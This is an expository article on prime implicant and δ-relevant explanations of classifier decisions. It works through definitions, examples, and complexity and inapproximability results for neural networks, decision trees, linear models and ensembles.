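# Computing prime implicant explanations for neural networks: hardness, convex relaxation and Frank-Wolfe heuristics

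## What a prime implicant explanation is

A prime implicant explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. The idea comes from the logic of Boolean functions. Researchers in explainable AI adopted it around 2018 because it gives an exact meaning to the claim that certain features are the reason for a decision. Such sets are hard to compute for neural networks, so much of the literature is about heuristics for finding approximate ones.

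A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a class. The input is a list of d values, called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, a patient's test results, or the answers on a loan application. A neural network usually computes a score first, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that a photograph contains a bird, and then uses the score to choose the class. A person can read a small decision tree to see why an input was assigned its class, but can't do the same with a network that has many thousands of weights.

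A local explanation concerns one decision about one input, whereas feature selection looks for variables that matter across all inputs. For images, the usual local explanation is a heatmap that gives every pixel an importance score. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) objected that researchers mostly judged such heatmaps by comparing them with human intuition about which features ought to matter. This is a weak test because a network may well rely on features that no human would pick. Prime implicant explanations instead start from a definition of what counts as an explanation.

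### Implicant, prime, minimum

Given a classifier f, an input x and a set S of features, we fix the features in S at their values in x and let the others take any possible values.

- S is an *implicant* if f returns the same decision in every such case: f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S.
- S is a *prime implicant explanation* if it is an implicant and no proper subset of it is one.
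- S is a *minimum explanation* if no implicant for this decision has fewer features.

Every minimum explanation is prime, because if a feature could be removed, the remaining features would form a smaller implicant. A prime explanation need not be minimum, however. Every decision has at least one prime implicant explanation. The set of all d features is trivially an implicant, and deleting features from it for as long as the rest still force the decision leads to a prime one. Adding features to an implicant always gives another implicant, because fixing more features only shrinks the set of inputs on which the decision must hold. So to confirm that an implicant is prime, it is enough to check that removing any single feature leaves a set that is not an implicant.

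A three-bit function is enough to see the definitions at work. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, draw it both as a logical circuit and as a small neural network:

Φ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3

The output is 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x3 is 0. Both conditions hold at the input (1,1,0). Fixing x3 at 0 keeps the output at 1 whatever x1 and x2 are, so {3} is an implicant. It is prime because the empty set is not an implicant, since the input (0,0,1) gives 0. Fixing x1 and x2 at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever x3 is, so {1,2} is also an implicant. It is prime because neither feature can be dropped, since (0,1,1) and (1,0,1) both give 0. Only {3} is minimum, because it has fewer features. The set {1,3} is an implicant but not prime, because feature 1 can be dropped.

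Both prime explanations are correct, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who sees only {1,2} might wrongly conclude that the third bit played no part in the decision.

### Where the idea and its names come from

In logic, a literal is a variable or its negation, and a term is a set of literals joined by AND. A term is an implicant of a formula if the formula is true whenever the term is, and a prime implicant if, in addition, no proper subset of its literals forms an implicant. The function Φ has exactly two prime implicants, "x1 AND x2" and "NOT x3". *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) treats being a prime implicant as a global property of the classifier, and defines an explanation as a prime implicant that is also true of the given instance. At (1,0,0) only "NOT x3" is true, so {3} is the only explanation. For an input with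 output 0, the explanations come from the prime implicants of the negated function, so the explanation at (1,0,1) is {2,3}.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, applied prime implicant explanations to classifiers that compute the probability of a class from a network of dependent variables. In their running example, a classifier decides university admission from four yes/no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and a good grade average. An applicant with all four is admitted, and the decision has three prime explanations, each sufficient for admission: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and the exam; or a first application, the exam and good grades.

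*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) extended prime implicant explanations to neural networks. It encoded the network as a system of constraints and used a solver to check whether the free features could change the decision. It distinguished "subset-minimal" explanations, which are the prime ones, from "cardinality-minimal" explanations, which are the minimum ones.

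A prime implicant explanation is also called a "PI-explanation", "sufficient reason" or "abductive explanation". Some papers, such as *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022), reserve "prime implicant explanation" for the smallest set. The original paper by Shih and colleagues describes the smallest subset in its introduction, but its formal definition requires only that no feature can be removed. It also uses "minimum-cardinality explanation" for a different concept, which keeps as few as possible of the features that are switched on and switches the rest off, whereas a prime implicant explanation leaves the rest free. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) lists the two as separate queries. The meaning of a claim about "the" prime implicant explanation of a decision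 therefore depends on which definition the paper uses.

On real data, a single decision can have many prime implicant explanations. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Its decision about one Republican had 30 prime implicant explanations, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. Ignatiev and colleagues then trained four neural networks separately on the same data and explained their decisions about the same man with sets of three to five votes. They suggested that the networks might generalise better than the earlier model. The more cautious reading is that these explanations describe the classifier rather than the congressman, so five classifiers can reach the same decision for five different reasons. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) defines prime implicant explanations for networks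 that classify graphs, where the decision must hold for every subgraph between the explanation and the full graph. It notes that these decisions can also have several explanations.

### Why the strict sets tend to be large

The decision must stay the same whatever values the other features take, which is a strict condition. For an image, it covers every combination of brightness values in the free pixels, and nearly all of these look unlike any real photograph. Even one combination that changes the decision disqualifies the set, however rare it is.

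Ignatiev and colleagues ran into this in 2018 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Their networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons, and only had to tell two digits apart. The prime explanations still took up 63.92% of the image on average, or about 500 of the 784 pixels, and they did not trace the digit. The strokes of a 1 often lie inside the strokes of some possible 3, so the explanation needs pixels beyond the ink of the 1 to rule out a 3. Which pixels it contained depended heavily on the order of deletion. When the researchers deleted pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the remaining pixels formed a block at the bottom of the image. They conceded that this explanation was logically perfect but gave no reasonable hint of why the network had chosen that digit.

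On small tabular data sets, prime explanations are usually only slightly larger than minimum ones. The same researchers tested twelve data sets with 9 to 32 features, where prime explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average and some decisions needed every feature. The search for minimum explanations finished in time on nine of these data sets. Minimum explanations were shorter by at most about two features on average, and usually by less than one. On the voting data, the average fell from 4.56 features to 3.46. The comparison wasn't possible for the digits, because the solvers did not find a single minimum explanation within an hour. But the tabular results suggest that most of the size comes from requiring the decision to hold whatever values the other features take.

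### Letting the decision hold with high probability

The obvious repair is to ask that the decision survive nearly always instead of always. In 2019 Wäldchen and colleagues gave this form for functions of bits. Fix the features in S, fill the others with independent fair coin flips, and call the result y. Then S is a *δ-relevant set* if

P( Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ

The set of all features is always 1-relevant, and every set is 0-relevant. When δ = 1, the definition reduces to that of an implicant, because every combination of bits has nonzero probability. Shih and colleagues had already mentioned a related idea, the "anchor", which is a part of the input that makes the same label highly likely when the rest is drawn from some distribution. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) describes the benefit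 as trading precision for smaller explanations.

At the input (1,1,1), Φ outputs 1 because of the first two bits alone. With only three bits, we can count the cases.

| Features held at 1 | Cases with output 1 | Probability of keeping the decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 5/8 |
| {1} | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| {2} | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| {3} | 1 of 4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2} | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
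| {2,3} | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 of 1 | 1 |

The only prime implicant explanation is {1,2}. For δ = 3/4, {1} is already δ-relevant. For δ = 5/8, even the empty set is δ-relevant, but it explains nothing, since it qualifies only because the function returns 1 on most inputs. A δ-relevant set is informative only if δ is well above the rate at which random inputs receive the same decision.

The row for {3} is surprising because fixing the third bit at its true value lowers the probability from 5/8 to 1/4. When x3 is random, it is 0 in half of the cases, and the output is then 1 regardless of x1 and x2. When x3 is fixed at 1, the output is 1 only if x1 and x2 are both 1. Adding feature 3 to {1} also lowers the probability, from 3/4 to 1/2. δ-relevance is therefore not monotone, since a set can be δ-relevant while a larger set that contains it is not.

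Because of this, testing the removal of each feature singly is not enough to show that a δ-relevant set is subset-minimal, although it is enough for an implicant. Removing any one feature may leave a set that is not δ-relevant, while removing two or more together leaves one that is. Izza and colleagues give a fast algorithm for decision trees that has this limitation. It does not guarantee subset-minimal sets, although most of the sets it found in their experiments were subset-minimal.

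Using δ-relevant sets also requires choosing a probability distribution for the free features, because δ-relevance depends on how often those features take each value, while being an implicant depends only on which values they may take. Suppose the third bit is 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The set {1} would then keep the decision with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 instead of 0.75, even though the classifier and the input are the same.

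### Rate and distortion

Networks return scores, and a count of kept and lost decisions throws most of that information away. Macdonald and colleagues therefore measured how far the score moves. They choose a distribution for random inputs, draw one, and overwrite it with the true values of x on the set S. Call the result y again. The *distortion* of S is the expected squared change in the score,

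D(S) = E[ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))² ]

and its *rate* is the number of features in S. They borrowed both words from the theory of lossy data compression. There one stores a shortened description of a signal and accepts some error in the reconstruction. Here the features in S are the description, random values fill in what is missing, and the error is the movement of the score. The task is to find the smallest rate that keeps the distortion below a chosen limit, or else the smallest distortion for a given rate. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) takes the second form, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature in place of a plain yes or no.

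For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 this is the δ-relevant set in other words. The squared change is 1 if the output flips and 0 if it does not, so its expected value is the probability of a flip:

D(S) = 1 − P( Φ(y) = Φ(x) )

A set S is then δ-relevant exactly when D(S) ≤ 1 − δ. At (1,1,1), the distortion is 3/8 for the empty set, 1/4 for {1}, 0 for {1,2} and 3/4 for {3}. Macdonald and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the square, so their equivalent threshold is (1 − δ)/2.

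With graded scores, the two notions are not equivalent. Suppose the classifier labels an input "bird" whenever its score is above 0.5. A drop from 0.99 to 0.60 leaves the decision unchanged but adds 0.39², or about 0.15, to the average. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the decision but adds only 0.0004. So a small distortion does not guarantee that the decision is safe for inputs near the threshold, and a sizeable distortion need not put it in danger for inputs scored well above it.

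### Shapley values answer a different question

Many readers will know another way of attributing a decision to features, the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It starts from a characteristic function ν, which assigns a value to every subset of features. For a classifier this can be the expected score when the features in the subset keep their true values and the rest are random. The Shapley value of feature i is

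φ_i = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S) )

The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the score when i is fixed, taken over all orders in which the features can be fixed. The Shapley values of all the features sum to the difference between the score with every feature fixed and the score with none fixed.

For Φ at (1,1,0), the Shapley values of features 1, 2 and 3 are 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24, which add up to 3/8, the difference between 5/8 and 1. The prime implicant explanations {3} and {1,2} show that feature 3 is enough by itself and that features 1 and 2 are enough together but not singly. This cannot be read off from the Shapley values, but the prime implicant explanations do not rank the features within a set. At (1,1,1), the Shapley values are 7/24, 7/24 and −5/24, and the third is negative because fixing the third bit lowers the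 probability.

Wäldchen and colleagues explain the difference in terms of cooperative games. Shapley values divide a coalition's winnings among its members, whereas finding a relevant set means finding a small coalition that is sure to win enough.

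## How hard it is to check and to find an explanation

Complexity theory gives a general reason to expect the trouble that Ignatiev and colleagues had with minimum explanations, even for tiny digit networks. It sorts problems by how fast computing time must grow with the problem's size, which here means the size of the classifier and the number of features d. A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the problem's size. The results below all concern the worst case. A hardness theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast for every network and input, but many networks may still be easy to explain.

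### Complexity classes and the tasks that need them

If a set S is not an implicant, some input y agrees with x on S but gets a different decision, and y serves as a short proof. Finding y may take a long time, but checking it takes only one run of the classifier. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can confirm in polynomial time, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. The question "is S an implicant?" therefore belongs to coNP. A "yes" has no obvious short proof, because the decision must stay the same for all 2^(d−|S|) ways to fill in the free features of a Boolean input.

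An implicant with at most k features exists if there is a set S of at most k features such that, for all y that agree with x on S, the decision stays the same. Problems with this "there is ... such that for all ..." pattern form the class Σ₂ᵖ, part of the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The class is also called NP^coNP, where the superscript stands for an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any coNP question in one step. With such an oracle, S itself is a short proof, because a single call confirms that it is an implicant.

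When δ is below 1, a δ-relevant set can have some counterexamples, so whether a set S qualifies depends on how many there are. Checking this is a problem in PP, the class of questions of the form "do more than half of the possible fillings give this result?" The related class #P contains the counting problems themselves, where the answer is a number. Searching for a small δ-relevant set belongs to NP^PP, because one can guess a set and use a PP oracle to check it.

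A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in the class. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, but most researchers believe that it does, that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, and that #P is harder still.

### ReLU networks can imitate any circuit

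The classical hardness results are about Boolean circuits, which combine bits with AND, OR and NOT. They carry over to neural networks because a network can imitate any circuit. The most common type of artificial neuron, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). For inputs that are 0 or 1,

NOT x = max(0, 1 − x)

x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)

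x OR y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

The AND neuron outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, since otherwise x + y − 1 is at most 0. The formula for OR follows from the other two. Applied to the example from the last section, Φ = (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3, they give a small network, which Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, draw next to the circuit:

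a = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), b = max(0, 1 − x3), output = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

All the weights and constants are −1, 0 or 1. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that an algorithm can turn any circuit into an equivalent ReLU network in polynomial time. Where a wire in the circuit skips a layer, the algorithm inserts neurons that pass the value on unchanged. It uses weight 0 to connect neurons in neighbouring layers that have no wire between them.

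An algorithm that quickly explained every ReLU network would therefore also quickly explain every circuit. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, because the hardness results of Barceló and colleagues hold for a small fixed number of layers. But the argument relies on networks built by hand to encode a logical puzzle, and training may not produce such networks.

### Checking an implicant, finding a prime one, finding a minimum one

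Barceló and colleagues proved that checking an implicant is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. A short construction makes the hardness plain. Take a circuit C and ask whether any input at all makes it output 1. This is the satisfiability problem, SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Add one bit t as a switch and define

Φ(y, t) = C(y) AND t

At any input with t = 0, Φ outputs 0. The empty set is an implicant for this decision if and only if Φ outputs 0 everywhere, which is true if and only if C never outputs 1. So a fast way to check implicants would also solve SAT quickly.

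The same construction shows that finding even one prime implicant explanation is hard. If C never outputs 1, then Φ is constant and its only prime explanation is the empty set. Otherwise, every prime explanation contains at least one feature. So a fast algorithm that returned any prime explanation would again settle SAT. Audemard and colleagues show that deriving one prime implicant has no polynomial-time algorithm for networks of on/off neurons unless P = NP.

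However, finding a prime explanation is not much harder than checking an implicant, because it can be done by deleting features one at a time, which takes only d checks. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) gives this procedure as an algorithm.

The same cannot be said of minimum explanations. A prime explanation comes with no sign of whether it is the smallest. An image of 784 pixels has about 2 × 10²² sets of ten pixels, so trying them all is out of the question. For ReLU networks, Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether an implicant with at most k features exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They translated it from a problem about the shortest implicants of logical formulas, whose completeness Umans had established earlier. The practical difference is considerable. Modern SAT solvers often handle NP and coNP questions well, but a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem may need exponentially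 many calls to such a solver in the worst case, as Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) note in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*

Finding a minimum explanation is so hard because the problem combines "there is" with "for all". Finding the fewest features one has to change to flip the decision is easier, because a single changed input is proof enough. Barceló and colleagues showed that this problem is only NP-complete for ReLU networks. For this easier problem, they could also show that networks with 36 layers make it strictly harder than networks with 6, provided that the weights have few digits and an assumption about finer complexity classes holds.

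### Finding a small δ-relevant set

δ-relevant sets can be smaller than implicants, but they are harder to find in the exact version of the problem. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-relevant set with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. Some well-known problems in planning under uncertainty are complete for the same class.

The value δ = 1 is excluded because checking then needs no counting. A 1-relevant set is an implicant, which a single counterexample can rule out, and the problem drops back to Σ₂ᵖ. Checking that 95% of the fillings keep the decision requires knowing how many counterexamples there are. In the theorem, δ is fixed and not part of the input, so each allowed value defines a separate problem, and each of these problems is hard.

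In their 2019 preprint, Wäldchen and colleagues showed that the problem is in NP^PP for all δ between 0 and 1, but proved that it is NP^PP-hard only for δ of at least 1/2. They proved hardness for the whole range in the journal version.

### How the hardness proof works

The proof starts from E-MAJ-SAT, which is already known to be NP^PP-complete. Its input is a formula Φ(u, r) with k choice bits u and some random bits r, and the question is whether some setting of u makes Φ true for more than half of all values of r. The search for a δ-relevant set differs in three ways. An explanation can only fix features at the values they already have, whereas the choice bits can be set freely. It may use any features up to a limited number, instead of k bits given in advance. And the threshold is at least δ rather than more than half. The proof removes these differences one at a time.

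The first step gives each choice bit u_i a duplicate v_i. In the input to explain, every u_i is 0 and every v_i is 1. Fixing u_i stands for choosing the value 0, and fixing v_i stands for choosing the value 1. For this to work, only the cases in which the two copies agree should count. The new function therefore uses one more random bit t:

Φ'(u, v, r, t) = Φ(u, r) XOR ( (u differs from v) AND t )

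If u and v agree, the second part is 0 and Φ' equals Φ. If they differ anywhere, XOR with the coin flip t makes the result true exactly half of the time. Those cases pull the probability neither above one half nor below it. If p is the probability that Φ is true when the copies agree, and q the probability that they agree, then

P(Φ' = 1) = 1/2 + (p − 1/2) · q

This is above 1/2 exactly when p is. For example, the formula Φ(u, r1, r2) = u AND (r1 OR r2) has a single choice bit, u. Choosing u = 1 makes it true with probability 3/4, so the answer to E-MAJ-SAT is yes. After the translation, there are four options.

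| Fixed features | Choice it stands for | P(Φ' = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| u at 0 | u = 0 | 1/4 |
| v at 1 | u = 1 | 5/8 |
| both | contradictory | 1/2 |
| neither | none made | 7/16 |

Fixing v is the only option that brings the probability above 1/2, and it represents the right choice. In general, fixing both copies of a bit never works, because the copies then always differ and the probability is exactly 1/2. Leaving both copies free never helps, because if the probability is above 1/2 with both free, we can fix one of them and keep it above 1/2.

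So far only the copies u and v, K features in total, may be fixed. The second step removes this restriction by ensuring that fixing other features brings no advantage. Each of the K features gets a partner bit with value 1, and the function now also requires, for each pair, that the feature has its given value or the partner is 1. Fixing either member of a pair guarantees this, so K fixed features are enough to cover every pair. A pair with neither member fixed satisfies its requirement with probability 3/4, and three such pairs all do so with probability 27/64, which is below one half. A successful set of K features can therefore miss at most two pairs, which leaves at most two features to fix elsewhere. The proof makes these useless by replacing every remaining bit with the XOR of three copies, which is still 0 or 1 with equal probability when two of the copies are fixed.

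The last step changes the threshold. If δ is above 1/2, the proof combines the function with an independent random event using OR. For example, an OR with a fair coin turns a probability of 1/2 into 3/4. If δ is 1/2 or less, the proof uses AND instead. A function of d bits is true with a probability that is a multiple of 1/2^d, so any probability above 1/2 exceeds it by at least 1/2^d. An event built from roughly d² new bits is precise enough to separate the two cases. The proof also adds a long AND of new bits, all 1 in the given input, which makes the function true there, so the decision is kept exactly when the function is true. This AND is long enough that fixing k of its bits doesn't change the answer.

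The two versions of the theorem differ because the steps come in a different order. The preprint changed the threshold before making the other features unprofitable, so the comparison with 27/64 relied on δ being at least 1/2. The journal version makes this comparison while the threshold is still 1/2 and introduces δ only afterwards.

### A probability gap makes sampling sufficient

Much of this hardness comes from cases that hardly matter in practice. Suppose δ = 0.95 and some set keeps the decision with probability 0.95 − 2^−d. We can't distinguish this set from a δ-relevant one with any feasible number of random samples, but few users would mind if it were accepted as δ-relevant.

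Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also study a version with a gap γ. The answer has to be yes if some set of at most k features is δ-relevant, and no if every such set falls short even of δ − γ. In between, either answer will do. To check one set, fix its features, fill in the others at random n times, and accept if at least a fraction δ − γ/2 of the samples keep the decision. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability of a wrong answer is at most e^(−nγ²/2). This is at most 1/3 for

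n = ⌈ 2 ln 3 / γ² ⌉

With γ = 0.1, that is 220 samples, and about 2,800 reduce the chance of error to one in a million. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so an image with a million pixels needs no more samples than one with a hundred.

BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. With the gap, the problem of finding a small δ-relevant set drops from NP^PP to NP^BPP. Checking a set is now easy, but there are still exponentially many sets to choose from. Even approximating the size of the smallest set is NP-hard, with or without the gap.

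Sampling controls only the absolute error, which is enough for δ-relevance because the probabilities of interest are large. This is consistent with a result of Barceló and colleagues, who showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm approximates the number of inputs that a ReLU network accepts, given some fixed features. Their result concerns approximation with a small relative error, which is infeasible when the accepted share is something like 2^(−100).

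The theorems assume that the free features are independent fair coin flips. The Anchors method instead draws them from a distribution near the given input. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that their hardness results extend to many such distributions.

### Linear models, trees and ensembles

Simpler classifiers avoid some of this hardness, but which part depends on the classifier. The table combines results from Barceló and colleagues, Audemard and colleagues and, for ensembles, Bassan and colleagues. The last column is about counting exactly how many ways of filling in the free features lead to a given decision. Checking δ-relevance exactly requires this count.

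| Classifier | Check an implicant | Find one prime explanation | Implicant with at most k features? | Count the fillings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | P | polynomial time | P | #P-complete |
| Decision tree | P | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Ensemble of trees or of linear models | coNP-complete | hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-complete |

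"Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The row for decision trees also holds for free binary decision diagrams. These are like trees, but their branches may merge again, and no path tests the same feature twice.

A linear model adds up weighted features and outputs 1 if the sum w·x + b is at least 0. For an input x where the output is 1, Barceló and colleagues define the importance s(i) of a feature as w_i if x_i = 1 and −w_i if x_i = 0, which is how much the sum drops when the feature flips. A set of fixed features is enough to explain the output if the sum stays at or above 0 when every free feature with positive importance is flipped. Sorting the features by importance and fixing them from the top until this check succeeds gives a minimum explanation. With weights (3, −5, −2), b = 2 and x = (1, 0, 1), the sum is 3 and the importances are 3, 5 and −2. Flipping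 the second feature brings the sum down to −2, so at least one feature must be fixed. Fixing the second is enough, because the lowest possible sum is then 0.

Sorting the features by importance also shows which ones to fix in the probabilistic case. The decision stays the same if the importances of the flipped features add up to no more than the original sum. Freeing a less important feature instead of a more important one can only lower this total, so the best set of any given size consists of the most important features. This leaves at most d + 1 candidate sets. Computing their probabilities exactly is #P-hard, but sampling estimates them well enough if one accepts a gap between the required probability and the one achieved. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses a relaxation of this kind to compute small probabilistic explanations efficiently.

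In decision trees, by contrast, counting is easy and choosing is hard. One can check a set of features by following every branch that the fixed features leave open and seeing whether all the leaves reached have the same class. Adding up the probabilities of reaching the leaves with the original class gives the exact probability of keeping the decision. But finding the smallest implicant is NP-complete even for a single tree. Barceló and colleagues prove this by reduction from the problem of deciding whether a directed graph has k nodes such that every other node has an arrow coming in from one of them. They build a tree with one feature per node. For the input with every feature set to 1, the implicants are exactly the sets of nodes with this property.

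Deleting features one at a time finds a prime implicant explanation for a tree in polynomial time, but this method fails for δ-relevant sets, which allow errors, because δ-relevance is not monotone. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds subset-minimal or smallest δ-relevant sets for trees. This is a worst-case result, and the same paper reports minimum explanations, with δ = 1, for trees trained to recognise the digit 1 in MNIST.

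Which classifier is easier to explain also depends on the question. In 2024, Bassan and colleagues studied sets of features that determine the decision for every input, not just one given input. Finding the smallest such set takes polynomial time for decision trees but is coNP-complete for linear models. When explaining a single decision, linear models are the easier of the two.

Practitioners often combine many simple models by a vote, as in random forests and boosted trees. Bassan and colleagues showed in 2025 that this removes nearly all the advantages simple models have for computing explanations. Checking an implicant becomes coNP-complete and finding a minimum explanation becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as for neural networks, even if every model in the ensemble has constant size. Voting does not change the complexity for neural networks, because one larger network can compute the same function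 as the ensemble.

How many models it takes to make an ensemble hard to explain depends strongly on their type. Two linear models are enough to make checking hard. The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a given list add up to exactly a target T. One linear model can test whether a sum is at least T and another whether it is at most T, so both tests pass only when the sum is exactly T. With five linear models, finding a minimum explanation is already Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Some of these tasks are easier for trees. For any fixed number of trees, checking an implicant and finding one prime explanation take polynomial time, but finding a minimum explanation is NP-hard, even for one tree. The polynomial-time algorithms go through the combinations of one leaf from each tree, so with k trees of m leaves their running time grows like m^k. Three trees with 100 leaves each give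 a million combinations, and 100 such trees give 10²⁰⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise anyone who needs explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones.

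## Why approximating the smallest explanation is also hard

If the smallest δ-relevant set is too hard to compute, a somewhat larger one may be good enough. An algorithm has approximation factor c if, for every classifier and input, it returns a δ-relevant set with at most c times as many features as the smallest one. Many NP-hard problems have fast algorithms with a factor of about 2.

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that the search for δ-relevant sets is not one of them. Let δ and α be any numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a δ-relevant set within a factor of

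d^(1−α)

of the smallest, where d is the number of features. Returning every feature already achieves the factor d, provided that the smallest set has at least one feature. With 10,000 features, the theorem's factor is 100 for α = 0.5 and about 4,000 for α = 0.1, so as α shrinks the theorem rules out nearly everything better than the trivial answer.

### Hiding a formula behind a long AND

Macdonald and colleagues give the simplest version of the proof. They start from SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of n variables z1, …, zn makes a logical formula C true. From C, they build a classifier and an input for which the decision has a small δ-relevant set if C is satisfiable and only huge ones otherwise. An algorithm that reliably came close to the smallest size could therefore be used to decide whether C is satisfiable.

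The input being explained is all ones, so fixing features can make a variable true but never false. Leaving the variable free doesn't reliably make it false either, because it is then true half of the time. The proof therefore replaces each variable z_i with the AND of q separate features, called its copies. Fixing all q copies at 1 makes z_i true, while leaving them all free makes it false except with probability 2^−q.

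Take C = z1 AND NOT z2. With one copy per variable, fixing z1 satisfies C only half of the time. With five copies each, fixing the five copies of z1 satisfies C with probability 31/32, since z2 comes out true only if five coin flips all give 1. For n variables, the chance that any variable meant to be false comes out true is at most n/2^q. This is no more than 1 − δ if

q = ⌈ log₂( n / (1 − δ) ) ⌉

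The classifier then joins C to a long AND of new features v:

Φ(u, v) = C(z1, …, zn) OR (v1 AND v2 AND … AND v_(m+p))

The AND makes the output 1 on the all-ones input whether or not C is satisfiable. Without it, writing down an input with output 1 would require knowing a satisfying assignment.

If C is satisfiable, fixing the copies of the variables that are true in some satisfying assignment takes at most k = nq features and keeps the output at 1 with probability at least δ. If C is not satisfiable, Φ reduces to the long AND. Any set of at most m features then leaves at least p of the AND's bits free, and these are all 1 with probability at most 2^−p. Since p = ⌊log₂(1/δ)⌋ + 1, this probability is below δ, so no set of at most m features is δ-relevant.

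The last step is to choose m. In the satisfiable case, an algorithm with approximation factor d^(1−α) returns at most k·d^(1−α) features, so the size of its output distinguishes the two cases as long as this bound is below m. Increasing m also increases d = k + m + p, but d^(1−α) grows more slowly than m, so a large enough m always satisfies this condition. Macdonald and colleagues set m to the larger of 2k(k^(1−α) + p^(1−α)) and (2k)^(1/α) + 1, rounded up.

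### The numbers for ten variables

For a formula with n = 10 variables, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the construction gives these sizes.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of each variable, q | ⌈log₂(10/0.1)⌉ | 7 |
| Extra bits in the AND, p | ⌊log₂(1/0.9)⌋ + 1 | 1 |
| Limit for the small set, k | 10 × 7 | 70 |
| Limit for the large set, m | (2 × 70)² + 1 | 19,601 |
| All features, d | 70 + 19,601 + 1 | 19,672 |

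If the formula is satisfiable, some set of at most 70 features is 0.9-relevant. If it is unsatisfiable, every 0.9-relevant set must contain all 19,602 bits of the AND, because a single free bit already lowers the probability to one half.

The factor d^(1−α) is √19,672, or about 140. An algorithm that guarantees this approximation factor would return at most about 9,800 features in the first case and at least 19,602 in the second, so the size of its answer would show whether the formula is satisfiable.

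With ten variables, SAT can be solved by checking all 1,024 assignments. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ assignments, while the classifier has only about four million features. A polynomial-time approximation algorithm would thus solve SAT in polynomial time.

### Probability gaps and neural networks

The probability gap from the last section makes it easy to check a given set by sampling, but it doesn't help here because the proof doesn't rely on probabilities close to the threshold. In the example, if the formula is unsatisfiable, every set of up to 19,601 features keeps the decision at most half of the time. The proof therefore still works if sets need to reach only 0.8, or even 0.51, instead of 0.9. Adding a few more bits to the AND extends it to still lower thresholds.

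*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) restates the result to show how wide the separation is. For every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish decisions that some set of at most d^ε features keeps with probability 1 − ε from decisions that no set of fewer than d − d^ε features keeps even with probability ε. For d = 10,000 features and ε = 1/4, some set of at most ten features keeps the decision 75% of the time in the first case, and no set of fewer than 9,990 features keeps it even 25% of the time in the second.

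The result also holds for ReLU networks, because they can imitate circuits using a constant number of layers and polynomially many neurons. *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* (Macdonald, 2020) states that approximating the smallest rate for a neural network within any non-trivial factor is NP-hard, even for a single limit on the distortion. Macdonald concludes that no algorithm will provably find small relevant sets, even where they exist.

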